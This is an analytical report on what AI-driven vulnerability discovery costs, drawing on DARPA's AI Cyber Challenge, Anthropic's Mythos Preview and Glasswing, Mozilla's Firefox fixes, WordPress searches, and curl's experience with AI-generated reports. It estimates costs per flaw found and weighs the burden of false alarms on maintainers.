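$359,000 / $152 = about 2,360 successes.

The submission counts and accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues published work out to only about 430 correct submissions, excluding duplicates. These were 203 proofs of concept, 99 patches, 91 bundles and nearly 40 judgements. By that count, each correct submission cost about $835 on average.

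DARPA may have counted duplicate submissions when it calculated the $152 figure. The team Lacrosse submitted more than 1,200 proofs of concept for a single flaw when its system broke down, and counting those would explain much of the difference between $152 and $835. DARPA may instead have left out the cost of cloud computing. Teams spent $82,000 on models, or about $190 for each of the 430 successes, which is closer to $152 but still doesn't match. Since DARPA has not explained its calculation, $835 is the safer figure for the cost of a success.

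Someone who wants to know the cost of a flaw has to divide by flaws:

$359,000 / 54 = about $6,600 per distinct planted flaw found

$359,000 / 43 = about $8,300 per distinct planted flaw patched

Both amounts cover the same spending, so adding them together would count it twice. Including the 25 real flaws lowers the first amount to about $4,500, which is still about 30 times the $152 that DARPA compared with bug bounties.

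### One system or seven

The $6,600 includes seven teams that often found the same flaws, while most organisations would run only one system. The table takes spending and accuracy rates from Zhang and colleagues and each team's flaw count from Kim and colleagues.

| Team | Total spending | Spent on models | Flaws found | Cost per flaw found | Correct patches | Cost per correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
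| Team Atlanta | $103,300 | $29,400 | 43 | $2,400 | 31 | $3,300 |
| Trail of Bits | $39,600 | $21,100 | 28 | $1,400 | 19 | $2,100 |
| Theori | $31,800 | $11,500 | 34 | $940 | 20 | $1,600 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | $75,400 | $12,200 | 28 | $2,700 | 14 | $5,400 |
| Shellphish | $57,800 | $2,900 | 28 | $2,100 | 11 | $5,300 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $39,800 | $1,100 | 41 | $970 | 3 | $13,300 |
| Lacrosse | $7,800 | $600 | 1 | $7,800 | 1 | $7,800 |

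On average, the systems spent about $1,750 per flaw found. Theori and 42-b3yond-6ug spent less than $1,000 per flaw, but nobody could have known beforehand which systems would do best. Running more systems finds more flaws, but each additional flaw costs much more. Team Atlanta found 43 planted flaws, and the other six teams together found 11 that it missed, at about $23,000 each.

Breakdowns also distort these costs. The low spending per point that Trail of Bits (2025) calls "remarkable efficiency" could partly reflect an early breakdown, since a system that stops working may also stop spending. Zhang and colleagues found that its system and Theori's scored little after the third and fourth of the final's seven phases. The likely trigger was a network-analysis program whose compiled files took up about a terabyte of disk space. 42-b3yond-6ug's cost per patch was very high because it lost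 most of its patch points to a fault in the software that submitted its patches.

Models accounted for less than a quarter of total spending. 42-b3yond-6ug found nearly as many flaws as Team Atlanta with a model budget about 1/27 the size, because it relied mainly on fuzzing and used models for supporting work such as generating starting inputs.

Zhang and colleagues tested fuzzing alone by running ordinary fuzzers three times, for up to six hours per entry point. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The runs took 8,906 processor-hours, which would cost about $450, or $13 per flaw found, at an assumed five cents an hour. But the researchers fuzzed only the entry points that led to planted flaws, and someone searching for unknown flaws wouldn't know which those are.

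The contest systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzers missed. For 15 of them, the system had a recent change to examine, and Zhang and colleagues credit the models' ability to reason about it. Others required an input in a complicated format, which a model could work out from the code. For a project that already fuzzes its software thoroughly, only these 22 would have been new. Dividing the whole $359,000 among them gives about $16,000 per flaw, close to the $17,000 of expert time that Ablon and Bogart's figures imply for one search before AI.

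### What the totals leave out

The $359,000 covers only the scored round. The largest cost it leaves out is the labour of building the systems. According to lkmidas, 42-b3yond-6ug had about 15 people working full-time on its system before the final. At RAND's $805 a day for a developer, a year of their work would be worth about $3.2 million, roughly 80 times the cost of running the system in the final. The real payroll was probably lower, since many of them were students.

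Development costs matter when estimating what it takes to create a system like the finalists', but a new user doesn't have to pay them again because DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open source. The $2 million awarded to each finalist would add about $71,000 per flaw if spread over the 28 flaws that Trail of Bits found in the final, or $2,000 per flaw if spread over 1,000.

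Teams also used a lot of computing before the scored round. Kim and colleagues report that each team received $100,000 of cloud computing for development and $150,000 of model credits donated by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Three practice rounds had budgets totaling up to $140,000 more. A team could therefore use up to $390,000 before the final, nearly three times its spending limit for the final.

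Human preparation also made the search cheaper. Every scored challenge came with harnesses, small programs that feed a fuzzer's inputs into the software, which saved the teams much of the setup work. The organisers included five challenges without harnesses but did not score them. They also checked the patches by hand, and the reported cost does not include that time.

### Real projects after the contest

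DARPA then offered the finalists another $1.4 million to use their systems on important real software, with a limit of $10,000 per project and $200,000 per team. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by the end of this effort in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the databases SQLite and Redis. DARPA paid out $830,000, or $10,000 per vulnerability. These payments were rewards, and the teams' own costs could have been higher or lower.

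These 83 flaws are better evidence of practical value than the planted ones, because they were in software that people use. The teams first had to adapt their systems, for instance to write reports for human readers and to accept a wider range of inputs. Organisations that run critical infrastructure have been slow to adopt the results. Theori had agreements with fewer than five such organisations.

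### How do general-purpose agents compare?

Finalists told Cybersecurity Dive that their systems are much cheaper than general-purpose models such as Claude. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits warned that a company might spend $50,000 or $75,000 on tokens without realising it and get little useful information. Theori sells its system and Trail of Bits promotes its own, so both benefit from this comparison. Six of the seven contest systems also spent more than $30,000 each in the final, although that covered 24 projects.

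The most direct comparison available is for patching. Zhang and colleagues gave an August 2025 version of Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, a proof of concept and crash report for each of the 63 planted flaws. It correctly patched 33 of them for about $120 in model fees, or less than $4 per correct patch. The contest systems together patched 43, most of which they first had to find. Those 43 included 16 that neither Claude Code nor a simple patching agent from Team Atlanta could fix.

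Checking Claude Code's patches took experts one person-week. At $805 a day, that is about $4,000, or $122 per correct patch, more than thirty times the model fees. The experts needed that time because 38% of the patches that passed the automatic tests were still wrong. For the two highest-scoring contest systems, the share was 16–21%.

Newer agents are probably cheaper than the 2025 contest systems. In CyberGym-E2E, GPT-5.4 found and fixed flaws in old versions of OSS-Fuzz projects for at most $15 each in model fees, while the contest systems spent an average of $1,750 per flaw found. The benchmark limited spending, and every task contained a flaw to find. These differences could explain much of the hundredfold gap, but probably not all of it.

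Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to allow simpler systems. They still see a use for the contest's combination of models and conventional tools, because models alone hallucinate and give different results from one run to the next. Bajaj and colleagues used the same combination in their 2026 search of the Linux kernel.

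## What has AI found in real software, and at what price?

In DARPA's contest, the organisers knew how many flaws they had planted and how much each team had spent. Nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains. Between 2024 and 2026, the largest public searches of real software went from finding one flaw to finding thousands of candidates, but the people who run such searches rarely publish what they spend.

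### From one flaw to five hundred

Google Project Zero (2024), a team of vulnerability researchers, believes that its agent Big Sleep was the first AI agent publicly known to have found a new, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. The flaw was in SQLite, a database engine in which Team Atlanta's system had found a less serious flaw during DARPA's contest. Big Sleep ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model and could browse the code and run it in a debugger. People first narrowed the search by collecting recent changes to SQLite and discarding the trivial ones by hand. They then had the agent look for related mistakes that the developers might have left in the code.

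The agent found a flaw only loosely related to the change it started from, and confirmed it by crashing the program. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they received the report, before it reached an official release. Google did not publish the cost or the number of runs that found nothing.

The team then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing and gave up after 150 processor-hours. At five cents an hour, that is $7.50 of computing, so the test was small. Google's fuzzing service had missed the flaw because it tested SQLite without the component that contained it. The team thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably have been at least as effective. By July 2025, Big Sleep had found another memory flaw in SQLite. According to The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability* (2025), Google said it had caught this one before attackers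 could use it.

The security company AISLE had a more striking result with OpenSSL, a library that encrypts a large share of internet traffic. AISLE's system found all 12 flaws fixed in OpenSSL's release of January 27, 2026. OpenSSL rated one as high severity, one as moderate and ten as low. Tomáš Mráz, chief technology officer of the OpenSSL Foundation, confirmed that AISLE had disclosed all 12. The count is unusually solid because OpenSSL accepted them all as vulnerabilities. Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, quotes AISLE's tally of 13 of the 14 CVEs assigned to OpenSSL in 2025. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* also credits someone at another organisation for the moderate flaw, so AISLE may not have been alone in finding it.

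AISLE disclosed neither the models it used to find these flaws nor the cost. It named four researchers who contributed. If all four had worked full-time on OpenSSL from August to December 2025, their labour would have cost about $350,000 at RAND's rate of $805 per person per day, or $23,000 for each of the 15 flaws in AISLE's two rounds of reports. If they had spent a tenth of their time on it, the labour cost would have been $2,300 per flaw. Either figure could be right, so the OpenSSL result is good evidence of what such a system can find, but not of the cost.

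A week after that release, Anthropic announced a much larger number, saying that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), the model used only its "out-of-the-box" abilities, and either a member of Anthropic's staff or an outside security researcher validated each flaw. Some flaws could crash a system, and others could corrupt its memory. Anthropic had only begun to report them, so maintainers had not yet accepted most of them. Anthropic did not say how much the work cost.

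### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of high- and critical-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Carlini and colleagues used the same simple scaffold as in their earlier searches. They assigned each agent a different file so that they wouldn't all find the same bug. In nearly every case, nobody guided the model after it started.

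Anthropic hired professional security contractors to check each report before it went to a maintainer. By April they had reviewed 198 reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly for 89% of them and were within one level for 98%. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if the remaining findings were as good, there would be more than a thousand critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones. But Anthropic sent the most severe findings for review first, so the 198 may not be typical. Maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of all the findings.

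The only prices cover two targets, OpenBSD (under $20,000) and FFmpeg (about $10,000). Anthropic has not published what it spent on the rest.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a programme that gave Mythos Preview to large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free model use, enough for 5,000 searches as large as the one of OpenBSD, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free credit, the model would cost $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, five times the price of Opus 4.6.

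Partners reported saving a lot of time. Palo Alto Networks estimated, according to Epoch AI, that advanced models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into systems) in under three weeks. In October 2026, Anthropic replaced the arrangement with a wider one, in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access to its models.

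### Firefox 150

Mozilla's use of Mythos Preview is the best-documented case from a software maker. Firefox 150 fixed 271 bugs that the model had found, of which Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier search with Opus 4.6 found 14 high-severity flaws, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity flaws fixed in Firefox in 2025. One release in 2026 therefore fixed about two and a half times as many high-severity flaws as were fixed in all of 2025.

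Mozilla built the scaffold itself. Its engineers had tried auditing code with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in earlier years, but false alarms made this impractical. After fixing the bugs that Anthropic reported in February 2026, they built a new system on top of their existing fuzzing infrastructure. It required an agent to prove each suspected bug by writing and running a test case. They began with Opus 4.6, watched it work and adjusted its instructions, then ran many copies in parallel, each on one file. When Mythos Preview became available, they could simply swap it in. They also built the steps for removing duplicates, sorting reports and getting fixes shipped.

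Mozilla's breakdown of all 423 security bugs it fixed in April helps separate the model's contribution from everything else.

| Source | Bugs fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other models in the same system | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other techniques | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

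Mythos Preview accounts for nearly three quarters of the bugs. But fuzzing and other older techniques still found 37, more than the 20 to 30 security bugs Mozilla usually fixed in a month in 2025 from all sources combined. Part of the increase must therefore come from more people working on security that spring, or from people working harder.

Many of the bugs Mozilla has described are sandbox escapes, which help an attacker only after another flaw has given them control of the process that displays a web page. The model also repeatedly tried a kind of escape that outside researchers had used, but an earlier change to Firefox's design blocked every attempt Mozilla described.

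The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla's view that an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs it had seen. On that account, the model found bugs faster and in greater numbers, but it is unclear whether it found them more cheaply, because Mozilla has published no total cost. If the model cost as much per finding as it did for OpenBSD, at most $417 to $833, the 271 findings would have cost at most $113,000 to $226,000. If each of the 100 or more people who contributed code spent one week on it, their time would be worth about $400,000 at RAND's rate.

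### Searching without the source code

Anthropic, AISLE and Mozilla all worked from source code. Much commercial software is available only in compiled form, so a person or an agent has to reconstruct what the program does. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) describes SLYP, an agent built for such programs. The researchers used it on Windows, mainly on background services that run with high privileges and accept requests from ordinary programs. SLYP found 39 zero-days, 31 in these services and 8 in kernel drivers. The researchers reported them all to Microsoft, which paid $203,000 in bounties. Twenty-three of the vulnerabilities have CVE numbers.

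The bounties average about $5,200 per flaw. Ablon and Bogart's figures imply that a search before AI took about $17,000 of labour, so someone with those costs would have lost money on this work. The researchers' own costs would also have to include building SLYP and its tools, which total nearly 29,000 lines of code.

Their benchmark shows what that effort bought. It consists of 20 Windows components with 64 vulnerable functions.

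| System | Vulnerable functions found | Cases with a working proof of concept |
|---|---|---|
| SLYP | 64 | 67.5% |
| Codex, standard setup | 61 | None |
| Claude Code, standard setup | 49 | None |
| Best existing static analyser | At most 35 | |

General-purpose agents spotted flaws nearly as well as SLYP, but they could not confirm any until the researchers gave them SLYP's tools for exploring and debugging Windows programs. With those tools, they became competitive at confirming flaws too. The special-purpose engineering therefore mattered mostly for confirmation, which takes up much of the human time in other searches.

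Bajaj and colleagues covered more kinds of software, including the Linux kernel, device firmware, web applications and XNU, the core of Apple's operating systems. For Linux and XNU they used Claude Opus 4.6, and more than 20 of their roughly 200 Linux crashes now have CVE numbers. For XNU, people chose which modules and types of flaw to examine, and a version of the kernel with memory checks confirmed the results. Some of the XNU bugs were not new, because the public source code lags behind the version on Apple's devices. In one run, the researchers forgot to start the program that translates compiled code into readable code, but the agent switched to a cruder tool and still found flaws.

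### WordPress at $20 a flaw

The cheapest flaws to find have been in WordPress plugins. TrendAI and CHT Security presented a search at the security conference Ekoparty Miami that cost about $20 per flaw. Their agents read the plugins' code, then set up a test website and tried each suspected flaw in a real browser. According to Help Net Security, this check removed more than 80% of the false alarms, and the researchers then verified each of the 300-odd findings themselves.

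The article also reports that the search used about 222 million tokens, which allows a rough check of the price. At Opus 4.6's list prices, they would cost $1,110 if they were all input and $5,550 if they were all output, or between $4 and $19 per flaw. Agents use mostly input tokens, so $20 per flaw is a cautious estimate if the researchers used a model with similar prices.

Searchlight Cyber spent about as much, $25 of computing, to find a flaw in WordPress itself. Wordfence's *A New Threat Landscape Meets A New Kind of Defender* (2026) describes it as the first flaw of its kind in WordPress's core code for a decade, and notes that the instructions for the search were adapted from ones used for a breakthrough in mathematics. The core code had received far more scrutiny than a typical plugin, so careless code alone cannot explain the low cost.

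In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, written for the news site CyberScoop, reporter Greg Otto (2026) describes a six-hour search using two free AI models and no coding experience. One model, Gemini Flash 3.8, suggested looking at WordPress plugins that manage files, since these are complex and popular but less closely studied than an operating system. Otto followed its directions, often without understanding the terms, and found a flaw in a plugin with more than 40,000 installations. An attacker could use the flaw to make an administrator's browser submit unwanted changes. A third party validated the report within 24 hours, and the flaw received a CVE number.

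Six hours of an expert's time would cost about $600 at RAND's rate, so even here labour was the main expense. The case shows that a beginner can succeed, but not how often beginners do, because a reporter who found nothing in six hours would probably not have published the story.

### What explains the differences?

| Search | Main model | Result | Who or what confirmed it | Disclosed cost or bounty |
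|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite, 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 flaw | A crash, then the developers | |
| OpenSSL, January 2026 | | 12 flaws | OpenSSL's maintainers | |
| Open-source software, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Over 500 flaws | Anthropic or outside researchers | |
| Operating systems, browsers and more, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Thousands of candidates | Contractors, for 198 reports | Under $20,000 for OpenBSD, about $10,000 for FFmpeg |
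| Firefox 150, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 271 bugs, 180 of high severity | Test cases and Mozilla's engineers | |
| Windows, 2026 | Several, in SLYP | 39 flaws, 23 with CVEs | Crashes in a debugger | $203,000 in bounties |
| Linux kernel, October 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 200 crashes, over 20 CVEs | Crashes | $10,000 bounty for one flaw |
| WordPress plugins, May 2026 | | Over 300 flaws | The researchers, by hand | About $20 per flaw |
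| WordPress core, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | A way to run code without logging in | The researcher | $25 |
| One WordPress plugin, November 2026 | Two free models | 1 flaw | A third party | Six hours, no model fees |

The OpenBSD search cost at most $417 to $833 per finding, 20 to 40 times the cost per finding in the WordPress plugins. Some of that difference may come from the price of the model. If Anthropic calculated the search's cost at list price, the same number of tokens from Opus 4.6 would have cost a fifth as much, which is still roughly four to eight times the WordPress figure.

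How hard the target is probably explains much of the remaining difference. The WordPress researchers used about 740,000 tokens per flaw. In Lu and Chen's tests on programs from CyberGym, runs used nearly four million tokens on average, and many failed. Help Net Security expects that finding flaws in a well-defended business program would be slower and cost more.

AI agents can confirm some types of flaw more easily than others. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory flaws partly because a tool called AddressSanitizer can confirm them. No comparable tool exists for flaws in a program's logic. Steven Yu of TrendAI reports that the WordPress agents got stuck when a test needed a working payment account or a code sent by text message. A person sometimes had to decide whether a feature was malicious or intended. Published counts therefore lean towards flaws that a machine can confirm, and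 are a poor guide to how many other flaws remain.

The model's effect is harder to separate from the scaffold's. Anthropic kept its scaffold nearly the same between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so the scaffold can't explain the jump from hundreds of findings to thousands, but spending could. Mozilla changed its scaffold and its model within a few months of each other. Of these, only the Windows study made a controlled comparison. There, the AI proved most flaws with one set of tools and none with another, and the choice of model also had a clear effect.

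### Can small, cheap models do as well?

If finding flaws depends more on the scaffold than on the model, a cheap model might be enough. Stanislav Fort, AISLE's chief scientist, tested this days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he isolated the relevant code for two of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight small or inexpensive models, many of them open-weight (free for anyone to download and run). All eight, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens, recognised the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw.

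The OpenBSD flaw, which depends on a subtle point of computer arithmetic, was much harder. One small model explained it completely and a second came close, but most missed the essential step, and one rated the code robust. The models' ranking also changed from task to task. The model that rated the OpenBSD code robust had assessed the severity of the FreeBSD flaw perfectly.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the models had a lot of help, including being told which code to examine and what kind of bug to expect. Fort had acknowledged that the tests did not require searching a whole codebase for flaws, but argued that a good scaffold would narrow the search in the same way.

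A bigger problem emerged when a reader's challenge led Fort to rerun the FreeBSD test on both the flawed and the corrected code, with six models run three times on each version. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected code. A model that nearly always answers "vulnerable" will flag nearly every known flaw, so the result on flawed code means little without the result on corrected code.

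In a whole codebase, nearly all the code is sound, and even a low rate of false alarms becomes overwhelming. Suppose a program has N files, of which n contain a flaw. A model flags a share s of the flawed files and wrongly flags a share f of the sound ones. The share of its alarms that are real is

n × s / (n × s + (N − n) × f)

The FreeBSD kernel has about 35,000 files. If 20 of them had a flaw and the model caught them all, a false alarm rate of just 1% would produce 350 false alarms, and about one alarm in 19 would be real. If each check took half an hour, the human work of checking alarms would cost roughly $900 to $2,300 per flaw at Pesoli and colleagues' hourly rates. If the model flagged two thirds of the sound files, as it did with the corrected FreeBSD code, fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be real. Corrected code is a deliberately hard test because it looks almost the same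 as the flawed version, so the false alarm rate for ordinary files should be much lower, but it would still have to be extremely low for a search of this size to be worth the cost.

Fort then ran such a search, described in *System Over Model*. A simple scanner sent every file in the FreeBSD kernel to GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. The model summarised each file, looked for common memory flaws, and reviewed its own findings several times. It never ran any code. The scan took ten hours. Together with a scan of OpenBSD's kernel and all the test runs, it cost less than $100.

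Hundreds of candidates passed the model's own review. Fort used coding assistants to examine the 30 to 40 that the scanner rated highest, and several were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one and began to fix it. The project's security team began investigating another, a memory fault about 26 years old.

This is a much better answer to the critics than the first test, because nobody told the model which files to look at. However, it doesn't establish a cost per vulnerability, because most of the candidates remained unchecked and the severity of the best find was still undecided. At the rates Pesoli and colleagues assume, checking 30 to 40 reports would cost $1,500 to $20,000, at least 15 times the model fees. Fort expects that the scanner would miss most of the flaws that AISLE's full system found in OpenSSL.

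The repeated reviews reduced false alarms at a price. Three of the models appear in both of Fort's FreeBSD tests.

| Same three models, nine runs each | Flawed code: reported the flaw | Corrected code: false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Shown only the relevant code | 9 | 4 |
| Shown the whole file, with repeated reviews | 6 | 1 |

The numbers are tiny, but they show the trade-off involved in any filter. In an outside test, *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran Fort's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models and found the same unreliability. Both models at first seemed to miss the known flaw, although a re-run qualified that result. Running a cheap model several times is affordable, but each run can add new false alarms for someone to check.

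AISLE found five of the seven flaws fixed in OpenSSL's April 2026 release, while Anthropic and the Chinese company Tencent also reported a few. AISLE also cites a later ranking by the University of California, Berkeley, based on public credits, that puts it first in three of eight categories, ahead of Google and Anthropic. These are real achievements by a company that combines models from several developers. But credits don't reflect how much each company spent or which programs it chose to search, and they leave out findings that are still secret. Both companies also have a commercial interest in the comparison, since AISLE sells the system around the model and Anthropic sells the model.

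Nobody has published the test that would settle the dispute, in which a cheap model and an expensive one search the same unfamiliar code with equal budgets that include the cost of human checking. For now, the evidence best fits Epoch AI's view that models were already good at spotting flaws before Mythos Preview, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. Since checking often costs more than running the model, that advantage could make an expensive model cheaper overall, at least for difficult code.

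### Does the age of a bug matter?

Announcements of AI findings often lead with the age of the oldest bug. The most famous bug that Mythos Preview found had been in OpenBSD for 27 years, and some of the OpenSSL flaws that AISLE found date back to 1998. A bug's age is evidence that earlier methods missed it or that nobody looked, but it is weak evidence of how much harm the bug could do.

The flaws vary in severity. The OpenBSD flaw lets an outsider crash a machine but not take it over. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Carlini and colleagues don't consider it critical and think it would be hard to exploit. Ten of the 12 OpenSSL flaws were low severity. But the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw gave an outsider complete control of a machine, and a 20-year-old Firefox bug was rated high severity.

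Recent flaws are just as varied. The flaw Big Sleep found in SQLite was probably exploitable but had not yet appeared in an official release. Bajaj and colleagues found a flaw in XNU that let an ordinary program overwrite memory it should not have been able to reach. That flaw was two and a half years old and obvious to anyone who looked at the right line.

Even a flaw's age can be ambiguous. FFmpeg's developers made the underlying mistake in 2003, but it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when they reorganised the surrounding code. A flaw's importance to a defender depends on how many people run the affected code, whether an attacker can reach it, and what the attacker gains. The Next Web's *Hackers are mass-exploiting two WordPress flaws, and AI found the way in* reports that attacks on the flaw in WordPress's core began within hours of the fix, because the software runs a huge number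 of websites and the attack required no login.

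## Who pays when finding bugs gets cheaper?

Anthropic's search of OpenBSD and Fort's scan of FreeBSD cost the searchers little, but other people then had to check the reports, write fixes and release updates. Pesoli and colleagues expect AI to shift scarce effort from finding flaws to reviewing and shipping repairs. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that progress in software security was now limited by how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch flaws.

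A company that searches its own code pays for both finding and fixing the bugs, so it has a reason to slow the search when its engineers fall behind. In open-source software, the searcher is often an outsider who decides how many reports to send and how carefully to check them first. The maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to do whatever checking and fixing the searcher leaves undone.

### False reports and the end of curl's bounty

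The fullest account of this burden comes from Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a free program and library for transferring data over the internet. He estimates that curl has thirty billion installations. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other blog posts from autumn 2026, he explains why the project can't ignore unwanted reports. Any of them may describe a real flaw, and some maintainers sell support contracts that oblige them to provide secure releases. If curl refuses to issue a CVE number for a genuine vulnerability, the reporter can also appeal and someone else will issue it.

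For years curl paid bounties for security reports. Chatbots then made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that didn't exist. Stenberg's talk *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop* describes reports that cited made-up functions and were so long that a maintainer needed considerable time to disprove each one. According to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*, curl received seven submissions within 16 hours in January 2026, and 20 so far that year.

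Bounties encourage false reports because sending one costs almost nothing. Suppose a report costs $1 in model fees and a valid one earns $500, which is within the range of average bounties that Ablon and Bogart found. Sending reports is profitable if more than one in 500 is valid. Checking 500 reports would cost the maintainers $25,000 at the lowest rate Pesoli and colleagues assume for validation.

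Before the project ended its bounty programme in January 2026, Stenberg tried several remedies, which the Linux news site LWN describes. A form that asked reporters whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports, until people stopped admitting it. Users were banned, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little.

Pesoli and colleagues note that Google, citing the arrival of AI, has instead adjusted its Android and Chrome rewards and bonuses to focus on high-value categories of flaw. This suits a buyer who expects plenty of ordinary reports and wants to pay more for rare ones. But unlike curl, Google can afford staff to reject the bad reports.

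### What did Mythos Preview find in curl?

Anthropic offered Stenberg access to Claude Mythos Preview through a Linux Foundation project. He never received it, so someone who already had access scanned about 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent a report on May 6, 2026. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, the security team spent hours on them and found only one to be real, of low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already covers, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that didn't affect security, with hardly any false alarms.

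Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview was mainly marketing. Other AI tools, including AISLE's, had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more CVEs. But those tools had already found the easier bugs, as Stenberg acknowledges, so the scan is a poor test of whether Mythos Preview is better than they are. It does show that "confirmed" in this case meant only that the model had checked its own work.

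### When the reports became accurate

By autumn the problem had changed. Stenberg writes that invented reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026. Curl has received hundreds of reports in recent months, all produced with some help from AI, and most are accurate and include a working way to reproduce the fault. Ending the bounty may have driven away people who were only after money, but models also improved in the same months, and the two effects can't be separated from curl's experience.

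Accurate reports can take more work to handle than false ones. A maintainer can close a false report after disproving it, but a real bug needs a fix, and a real vulnerability also needs an advisory and a CVE entry.

In late October, curl joined Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which scans open-source projects at their maintainers' request and leaves the maintainers to judge the results. On November 5, the scanner sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities, rating one as medium severity and 44 as low. The maintainers agreed that five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The last report was entirely wrong, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described.

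Of the 45 reports, 91% identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. At Pesoli and colleagues' assumed rates, checking all 45 costs $2,250 to $22,500, which is $450 to $4,500 per vulnerability or $55 to $550 per real problem. The 11% figure would have been somewhat higher a year earlier, because curl has since raised its threshold for low-severity vulnerabilities. Eleven of the bugs still needed attention when Stenberg wrote about them, and he was considering whether to stay in the programme if the findings remained so trivial.

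Not all of Anthropic's findings in curl have been trivial. In September, one of its researchers used the scanner to find a high-severity flaw that Stenberg calls one of curl's worst in a long time. The project brought its next release forward by two weeks to deliver the fix.

AISLE's example shows how those who search for bugs can take on more of the work. The company has found 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person, and its employees have written several dozen changes to curl's code. Stenberg has only praise for the arrangement.

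Since October 26, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. Only reports of high and critical flaws stay private. Over 90% of past submissions were below high severity. Attackers get slightly more time to exploit the flaws reported in public. Stenberg regrets this but sees no way to avoid it, because all the key maintainers are overloaded.

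### How many of Anthropic's findings have been fixed?

Besides its dashboard, Anthropic publishes a ledger with one entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. Most entries show little detail until the private disclosure period ends. A post on the security mailing list Openwall (2026) recorded the dashboard's first figures in May. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, has followed the numbers since, most recently in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

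| Date in 2026 | Candidates | Ledger entries | Marked fixed in the ledger | Patched, according to the dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 23,019 | 1,611 | 27 | 97 |
| July 21 | No update | 1,611 | 27 | No update |
| September 8 | 26,153 | 2,736 | 202 | 421 |
| November 2 | 37,966 | 7,349 | 217 | 629 |

The July figure attracted attention because Garrity (2026), in *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, presented it as evidence of a growing patch gap. But Anthropic had not updated the ledger for two months, and even in May its dashboard showed 97 patches. The lack of updates was itself a fair complaint. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026) had pointed out that ten flaws were already past Anthropic's 90-day limit for publishing details and that 168 more would reach it within a month.

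Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that by November the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Another 193 were awaiting a report, 1,654 were duplicates and 419 had been withdrawn. Garrity calls the result a "staggering failure" and stresses that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes between September and November while adding nearly 12,000 candidates.

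The figure of 15 is misleading because the dashboard's count of patches rose by 208 over the same period, from 421 to 629. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, notes that the dashboard counts every fix maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report, and that only 217 of the 629 are marked "fixed" in the ledger. It also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its criticism with an advertisement for its products. Even by the dashboard's count, maintainers have fixed only 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported to them, up from 6% in May.

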